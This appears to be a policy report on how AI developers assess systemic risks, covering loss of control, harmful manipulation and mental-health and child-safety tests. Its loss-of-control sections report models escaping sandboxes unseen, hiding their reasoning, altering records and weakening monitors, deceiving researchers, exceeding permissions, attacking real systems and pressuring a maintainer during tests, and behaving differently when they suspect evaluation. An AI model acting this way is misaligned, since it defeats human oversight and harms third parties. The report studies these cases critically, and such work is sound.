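Much of the evidence comes from the developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task. It had 10 business days of access, half the period in the Code's guideline.

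METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a "substantial step" above the previous generation on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence, apart from what Anthropic told it, was a contest in training a small language model. METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research but was uncertain. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

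Anthropic assesses whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures for Claude Opus 5.5 did not show such a doubling. METR then studied the company with much more internal access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

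Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace. AI's contribution would be about 1.5 times if it caused just over half of the extra 0.9, and 1.9 times if it caused all of the increase. Anthropic's decision is consistent with either figure, but the top of METR's range is well above 2. Mythos 5.2 would probably have crossed the threshold under OpenAI's practice, which is to assume a model has crossed when it can't rule that out.

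Outsiders can't settle the dispute because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that they depended on the redacted evidence.

Acceleration is also an indirect measure of loss of control, because a company could double its pace with models that always obeyed it, and slower models could still sabotage a company's work. Acceleration mainly indicates how much time people would have to notice and fix a problem.

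### Whether a model can hide what it is doing

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, written reasoning or both, and flags anything that looks wrong. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

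*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, reported AISI's finding that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Monitors have less reasoning to read when models can do this. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

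AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

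The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, scored 32% on the same measure.

These results measure the models' ability, since the models were following instructions. They are relevant to OpenAI's Tier 2, but a 45% success rate against the weakest defences falls short of reliable evasion. AISI has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

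The developers have seen some of the same changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own work and to weaken the monitoring of internal jobs. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with it. Even so, the attempts are more worrying than a high score in AISI's sandbox, because they are evidence of a tendency to undermine oversight.

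### Whether a model stays within its permissions

Developers can measure a tendency more directly by giving a model tasks and counting how often it exceeds its permissions. The results may differ from AISI's sandbox scores, because a model can be good at escaping but rarely do it. However, a low rate of misbehaviour is less reliable evidence than a lack of ability, because a new instruction or further training could raise that rate.

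A test of this kind helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 with the ability to do more complex work with less human help. OpenAI cancelled the launch in late September, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

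This is the clearest case of a loss-of-control test with a consequence, but the press accounts give neither the scores nor a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard beforehand or how far short the model fell. The decision also doesn't follow from the three published tiers, which describe a model's capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, and a less capable model might have failed in the same way.

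### The break-ins during tests

Some of the best evidence about models' tendencies came from accidents between January and July 2026, when models that were supposed to attack simulated targets attacked real ones instead.

Four of the cases involved Claude models in cyber tests by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

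One of the four cases happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay matters because a developer can't correct behavior it doesn't know about.

The fifth case occurred at AISI in July, during a cyber test of Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet to give it the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) wrote that no real-world harm resulted.

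OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents, but it still released the model. None of the company's planned tests had prompted the change, which is a reason to doubt how well such tests capture the risk.

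The incidents fall well short of loss of control as the Code defines it, since people could stop the models and did. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how common the tendency is, because it depends on how many models could reach the internet and how carefully people looked for incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, every measure of its tendencies becomes less reliable. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reported. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

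Anthropic tries to measure whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, not just whether it considers it. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

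Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices skewed the results, or by how much. Either direction is possible. A model might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, so a low rate of misbehaviour in tests would be too optimistic. It might also behave worse because it believes that nothing it does is real.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model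 has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

Nobody has a similar rule for good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Evaluators could check by running the same scenarios with and without the cues that reveal a test, and publishing the difference in misbehaviour. If newer models still did better without the cues, better training would be the more likely explanation.

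## How is harmful manipulation assessed?

Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, so every signatory has to assess it, but their methods differ widely. Google DeepMind has run experiments on thousands of people and set a threshold. OpenAI favours monitoring after release and has published no tiers. The risk is also awkward to test because finding out whether a model can change people's minds requires human volunteers, whereas a tester can check directly whether it has broken into a server. The Code concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and a company can't experiment on either.

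### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories. The company removed the category in April 2025. Fortune, which reported the change, said the category covered a model's ability to manipulate someone into a harmful action.

The risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. Unlike the Code, OpenAI doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that talked one finance minister into a disastrous policy would fit the Code's description better than OpenAI's examples. The emphasis on campaigns also makes monitoring look more suitable, because a campaign leaves more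 traces than a single conversation.

OpenAI's framework has a full table of tiers for each of the other three specified risks, but only a short paragraph for manipulation. The paragraph calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" because the field is so new. It also says "this risk tier" may change substantially, but doesn't define a tier. Google DeepMind's framework has a nearly identical note, but that note accompanies a defined threshold.

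The newness of the field doesn't fully explain the gap, since OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory but still published three of them. OpenAI's other reason is that it prefers monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind still described the threshold as exploratory in April 2026.

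The company also sets an alert threshold, which should warn staff that a model might reach the main threshold before its next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert, staff assess how close it is to the main threshold and prepare a response. Under the company's written policy, a model that reaches the main threshold needs a safety case before public release, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

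The method behind the tests comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people facts and arguments they can examine for themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues separately measure a model's "propensity" (how often it uses manipulative tactics) and its "efficacy" (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it). They look for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Google relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the threshold, because its framework is about harmful outcomes.

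### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. For half of the participants, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

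Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. In the public policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaigning group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

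The table shows where the researchers found a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Topic | Existing opinion grew stronger | Changed sides | Agreed to a petition or to advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI | No difference |
| Finance | More often with AI, most of all with manipulative instructions | More often with AI | No difference | More often with AI |
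| Health | Less often with AI that had no manipulative instructions | More often with AI that had manipulative instructions | No difference | No difference |

The model was usually more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance, but it was much less consistently so on health. A company that tested only one topic could therefore badly misjudge how persuasive its model is.

Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing at least one of the eight manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly on any policy measure. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the number of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict whether manipulation works.

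Much of the effect on policy opinions may therefore have come from ordinary argument, or from conversations holding people's attention better than cards do. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. This is less of a problem under the Code, which lists persuasion among the means of harmful manipulation. But a model could still move closer to Google's threshold by getting better at explaining things.

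Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the nine studies took place in an EU country, although the AI Act concerns effects on the EU market. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded voters in Poland, an EU country, as well as in the US and Canada, mainly by presenting relevant facts.

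The cards are a rather weak comparison, because someone planning an influence campaign without AI would hire writers or canvassers. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which models persuaded people better than paid human persuaders and political consultants did, which is closer to the comparison a regulator would want. They also report conflicting findings about personalised messages. One group found them significantly more persuasive, and another found only a small effect. These findings are relevant because the Code refers to personalised targeting, whose effect the nine studies did not isolate.

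### What Google reported at release

For the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Google used a smaller study of 610 people in the UK, 421 of whom talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results "did not near alert thresholds".

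A study of this size can miss a modest increase in persuasiveness. With 200 to 400 people per model and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. If each new model were a few points more persuasive than the last, every comparison between successive models could still show no significant change. Measuring every model against a fixed threshold would help Google catch this gradual increase.

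Google also ran simulated conversations, in which a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it had no instructions to persuade. Simulations like these are cheap enough to repeat on every version of a model. However, they can't show whether a real person would have been convinced, and the model may behave differently with real users. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real ones.

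Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported efficacy as an odds ratio. The highest on any measure of belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds for people who talked to the model with the odds for people who read the cards.

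An odds ratio can correspond to quite different effects. Suppose that 5% of the people who read the cards changed sides (the percentages here are invented). Their odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 0.19, which means that about 16% of the people who talked to the model changed sides. If 20% of the card readers had changed sides, the same odds ratio would give

0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9, and 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 47%

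The model would then have changed the minds of an extra 27 people in every 100, compared with 11 in the first case. Google's card gives neither the underlying percentages nor the alert threshold, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was or how close it came to the threshold. OpenAI's biology tests are easier to check because OpenAI publishes the scores that count as reaching its thresholds.

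Later cards contain less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, reports that the model had some ability to influence people but was below the alert threshold, and gives no figures. It acknowledges that tests may not bring out a model's full ability and that malicious users could work on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on those results for the next model because the company had found no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers.

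### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's compliance framework left out manipulation at first but now has two tiers for it. In its July 2026 summary of the framework, Anthropic names no manipulation test and gives no result. It mentions related work, including research on the emotional effects of AI and on political even-handedness, and tests of its usage policy with outside experts, but doesn't connect this work to the tiers. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary what score would put a model in the upper tier.

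xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, next to CBRN and cybersecurity. xAI's August 2025 framework had no separate category for it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all added the category after the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The Code was probably a large part of the reason, although Google was already researching manipulation before then.

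### Asking a model for propaganda

Another test measures whether a model agrees to help with harmful persuasion at all. The research organisation FAR.AI has asked leading models to persuade people on extreme topics. In its August 2025 results, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the cases where the topic was plainly harmful. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on such topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including ones about mass murder.

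So Google's model was the most likely to help, even though Google ran the most detailed manipulation experiments. This doesn't contradict Google's threshold decision, because the threshold concerns how persuasive a model is, not whether it refuses. But it shows that a company needs to test both persuasiveness and refusal.

FAR.AI's result is harder to reconcile with the outside testing that Google commissioned. Independent evaluators sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and their classifier rated few of the answers as overtly harmful. The difference may come from the prompts, because the average rate across such a varied set can be low even if the model often gives harmful answers to the few prompts that ask directly for persuasion.

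Compliance tests are easy to run and to set a limit for. They work best for requests that are obviously harmful. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Someone running an influence campaign could also avoid extreme requests by asking for 500 comments supporting a transport policy and posting them from 500 fake accounts. A model that refused to write such comments would also be useless to honest campaigners.

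### From one conversation to a whole population

None of these tests directly measures an effect on a large population. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 2% of them reply for long enough to have a proper conversation. The model changes the minds of 10% of those people, and a quarter of the converts still hold their new opinion on election day:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 500 votes

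These invented numbers illustrate how little of the chain an experiment covers. Akbulut and colleagues' method can estimate the 10%. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, so their results don't show how many people later changed back. They also paid participants, so the experiments can't show how many strangers would answer a message from a fake account.

The total also depends heavily on who does the persuading. If 100 million people already discussed politics with a popular chatbot, and that chatbot favoured one side, the same rates of persuasion and persistence would give 2.5 million votes. A threshold based only on how well a model persuades one person would not distinguish between the two cases, because the model is equally persuasive in both.

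Developers learn about real campaigns from monitoring, and sometimes describe the accounts they have banned in threat reports. These reports can show what operators use a model for, how they divide up the work and which safeguards they avoid. But the reports cover only detected campaigns, so a fall in the number of cases could mean that there were fewer campaigns or that they were better hidden. A developer can see the posts its model wrote, but needs data from social networks to find out how many people read them. To learn whether readers changed their minds, researchers would have to survey people who saw the campaign and similar people who did not.

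### Is monitoring enough?

OpenAI has a good argument when it comes to influence operations. Most operators can get plenty of persuasive writing from older models and human writers. Their main difficulty is finding an audience that trusts their accounts, and testing the model reveals little about whether they can. The text itself may also be harmless. The 500 comments about transport are manipulative because one person posts them all under false names, which only someone who can see patterns across accounts can detect.

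Google's framework lends some support to this view. It recommends against very costly measures to prevent theft of a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. That slow development would also give a monitoring team time to react, though Google still tests before release too.

The argument is much weaker for manipulation within a single conversation. A chatbot that pressures a lonely user or misleads an official may leave no pattern across accounts, and the person affected may never realise or complain. Experiments can measure this kind of influence before release. In simulations, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor. Monitoring would have detected this increase only after customers had used the model, if at all.

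Monitoring also stops working when a model leaves the developer's control, for example because someone steals it. And unless staff know how persuasive a new model is, they have little basis for deciding how closely to monitor it or which customers to allow to create accounts in bulk.

OpenAI claims only that monitoring suits "many" manipulation risks, and for the others it offers no alternative to testing. It could set a risk tier for those now, such as models that persuade people significantly better than professional campaigners do, and use a few hundred volunteers to test whether a model reaches it. The tier would be crude, but OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are also crude.

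Google's approach has not visibly affected a release so far, because every model in the reports discussed here stayed below the alert threshold. But measuring persuasion regularly gives a company a chance to notice when its models become more persuasive.

### Does a missing tier comply with the Code?

Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, including any that a company would rather monitor. OpenAI's public framework doesn't meet that standard for manipulation, but it is only a summary of what the AI Office receives. The stray reference to "this risk tier" might mean that the fuller document contains a tier for manipulation, or it might be left over from an earlier draft.

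If the confidential version includes a tier for harmful manipulation, OpenAI may comply, although withholding it would be hard to explain when the company publishes detailed tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If not, OpenAI appears to breach the measure.

OpenAI also writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still "in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. This statement is harder to attribute to summarising. The Code requires an estimate of severity and probability for manipulation too, but accepts one in words, so OpenAI could provide it before the science matures.

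## What happens to the risks the Code gives only as examples?

Harmful manipulation is on the Code's compulsory list, so a company without a tier for it would have to explain the omission to the AI Office. For the examples in Appendix 1.1, such as public mental health, privacy and the environment, a company needs tiers or other criteria only if it decides that one of them is a systemic risk from its model. OpenAI and Anthropic still test for several of these harms, some of them quite thoroughly. But they report the results as ordinary product safety, and neither has published a score that would stop a release for any of these harms.

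The table shows the grade that the clearest public evidence supports for each example. Anthropic's figures come from its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's come from the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model.

| Example in the Code | Clearest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Public mental health | OpenAI: 91.5% on mental health, 95.5% on emotional reliance. Anthropic: 60% of long conversations about self-harm handled appropriately, 94% in its own app | Test without a threshold |
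| Non-discrimination | Anthropic: 89.9% and 100% on the two parts of a bias test | Test without a threshold |
| Privacy | OpenAI: 96.6% on personal data. Anthropic: 86% of malicious computer tasks refused, in a set that includes surveillance | Test without a threshold |
| Freedom of expression | Anthropic: 2.1% of political prompts refused | Test without a threshold, for one narrow harm |
| Democratic processes | Anthropic: 99.7% of harmful election prompts and 90% of longer conversations handled properly | Test without a threshold |
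| Child sexual abuse material | OpenAI: 97.0% on sexual content involving minors. Anthropic: 99.9% on single harmful requests about child safety, 84% on longer conversations | Test without a threshold |
| Intimate images without consent | Anthropic describes a test but gives no score | Falls between the grades |
| Environment | No section in Anthropic's card | No grade |
| Non-human welfare | Anthropic's card has a chapter on the model's own welfare and no section on animals | No grade |
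| Economic security | Anthropic's card reports skill at professional work, as a capability | No grade |
| Concentration of power | No section in Anthropic's card | No grade |

Companies may still test for a harm marked "No grade" and publish the work elsewhere or report it only to the AI Office.

The grades also don't apply to other developers, and there is too little evidence to grade Google, xAI or Mistral. Google had outside evaluators send Gemini 3 Pro prompts about harm to democracy, which is the same general kind of test. xAI's August 2025 framework measures catastrophic misuse in deaths and dollars, and Mistral had no public framework by June 2026.

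### Where the scores appear

Anthropic puts most of these tests in a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness", where it checks the model against its Usage Policy, the company's rules for customers, and reports scores without a pass mark. In the next chapter, however, it compares the score from a test of influence campaigns with a tier for harmful manipulation in its compliance framework and explains why it considers the result inconclusive. Mowshowitz's outline of the November card for Mythos 5.2 has the same two chapters.

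OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra puts its simulated mental-health conversations in a chapter on health, next to a benchmark of medical advice, and its tests for users under 18 in a chapter on model safety. OpenAI says it runs its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards to ensure that the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't say what that bar is. The company may well have an internal limit for some of these harms, but readers can't check whether a model met it.

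A bad result can still change a product, but the company decides how to respond after it has seen the result. Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos 5 reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. It made another such change before releasing Fable 5.1.

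### How OpenAI built its mental-health tests

OpenAI's mental health work moved from a broad harm to a score in much the same way as a weapons test does. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how staff mapped the types of harm, began measuring them, checked their definitions with outside experts and then retrained the model.

OpenAI settled on two new categories in addition to suicide and self-harm. "Mental health" covers signs that a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance" covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The company wrote in its card for GPT-5.1 that it had added both to the baseline tests in its pre-release safety review.

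In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that more than 170 mental-health experts had helped with the work. The addendum compares ChatGPT's default model from August with an update from 3 October. OpenAI reports that the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. By this measure, bad replies about mental health fell by about 90%.

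Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI's own comparison starts from a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI builds its tests from cases that its existing models get wrong, and its models will probably improve more on the cases it is trying to fix than on conversations in general.

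### A low score that didn't stop a release

The new tests did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.1, although they were by then part of the safety review. The model's Thinking version, which reasons at greater length before answering, scored 68.4% on mental health and 78.5% on emotional reliance, according to figures OpenAI published later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it acknowledged that GPT-5.1 had scored lower on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

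That decision has a reasonable defence. OpenAI explains that the test conversations are close to a worst case, because they are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models that the new model has to recover from. A score of 68.4% therefore doesn't mean that nearly a third of distressed users get a harmful answer. OpenAI had also started to measure how often problems occur in live use, which is better evidence of how many people they affect.

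The choice of test cases also makes a fixed pass mark awkward. If OpenAI replaces the questions whenever its models learn to answer them, 90% on this year's test may be harder to reach than 90% on last year's. A company could avoid this problem with a relative rule, such as a promise not to release a model that scores significantly worse than its predecessor on the same questions unless the company adds a safeguard that makes up the difference. This rule might have delayed GPT-5.1, and it would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 if the new system prompt had fully restored the scores.

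The tests have since become more realistic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated users who respond to what the model says, so a conversation can get worse in ways that a fixed script would miss. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) included the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. Astra then improved in all six categories, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance.

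In the August update, OpenAI also says it runs its mental-health tests with the model at its lowest reasoning settings, because that is how most people use it. Weapons testers instead try to draw out a model's full ability. Both choices make sense, because an attacker will look for the strongest setting, while a person in distress will probably use ChatGPT's default.

### Single replies and whole conversations

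Anthropic tests similar topics but counts failures differently. Its *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests that use three kinds of single messages: clear signs of risk, harmless questions on topics such as suicide prevention, and ambiguous cases such as fiction. Without the harmless questions, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model gets credit only if it behaves appropriately throughout. OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that comply with its policies.

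The difference can be large. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of giving a safe reply each time, and each reply is independent of the others (the numbers are invented). The chance that a conversation with 30 replies contains no unsafe one is

0.98^30 ≈ 55%

The same model would score 98% if testers counted replies and 55% if they counted conversations. Real failures tend to cluster in a few conversations, which would narrow the gap, but a regulator still can't compare the two companies' scores directly. Counting whole conversations seems closer to what matters, since one terrible reply may be enough to hurt someone.

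Fable 5.1 safely handled 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but only 60% of longer conversations. Mythos 5 had scored 54% on longer conversations. Both scores for longer conversations have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be chance.

Reviewers found changes that the scores don't show. The new model was more likely to ask directly whether someone was having suicidal thoughts, and less likely to suggest holding ice or other substitutes for self-harm, which clinicians dispute. However, it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and sometimes agreed with a user's fears about seeking help.

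With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own app, the score on longer conversations rose to 94%, a far larger rise than chance would explain. But the system prompt doesn't come with the API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. Anthropic encourages those companies to add comparable safeguards and says its other API protections also help, but gives no score for the combination.

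The gap between 60% and 94% matters for whether mental health could be a systemic risk. Harm from Claude could spread to other companies' products mainly through the API, so the 60% score is more relevant to the Code.

Anthropic also tests conversations about disordered eating. Fable 5.1 handled 95.7% of single risky requests safely without the system prompt and 99.4% with it. Staff review longer conversations but do not score them. They found the model had become more willing to comment on users' health from photographs of their bodies, and that the system prompt reduced this.

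### What prompted the mental-health work

Testing grew after reported deaths and lawsuits. In one case over a US teenager's death, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. The company also promised to improve its responses to signs of a mental-health crisis.

Legal pressure probably sped up the work but may not have started it. In the original GPT-5 card, in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to establish better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also said the company was working on emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear).

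The same post shows how two of the Code's examples, mental health and privacy, can conflict. OpenAI had human reviewers look at conversations in which users planned to harm other people, and it could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. A company might count that policy as a failure if it scored only mental health, but as a success if it scored only privacy.

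### Child safety and sexualised images

Anthropic's child-safety tests show the same pattern as its self-harm tests. Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations, it behaved appropriately 84% of the time through the API and 100% in Anthropic's app. Recent Claude models scored between 84% and 89% through the API, and the differences are within the margin of error.

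In some of the failures, the model answered requests that seemed academic or protective with specific details of how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that this gave abusers no meaningful help because books on protecting children contain the same details. To set a threshold, a company would have to decide in advance how much detail counts as help.

Claude produces only text and can't make abusive images itself, so Anthropic tested whether the model would help someone build or run a system that makes or distributes child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5, that a small number of responses gave some technical help, and that extra safeguards made such responses rarer. The company doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model failed.

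OpenAI does publish scores for related categories. After the October 2025 update, GPT-5's score rose from 78.5% to 91.0% on exploitative sexual content and from 90.6% to 95.9% on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on content involving minors (93.5% against 95.7%), although the Thinking version improved from 93.5% to 97.0%. These scores are for a chatbot's responses, so they are weak evidence of whether an image generator would undress a person in a photograph.

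In 2026, a controversy over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, drew public attention to the harm of intimate images made without consent. xAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which lists such images as an example of a risk to consider. But xAI's August 2025 framework measures harm in deaths and financial damage, which are poor measures of this kind of harm.

After the controversy, the EU banned "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, introduced the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December.

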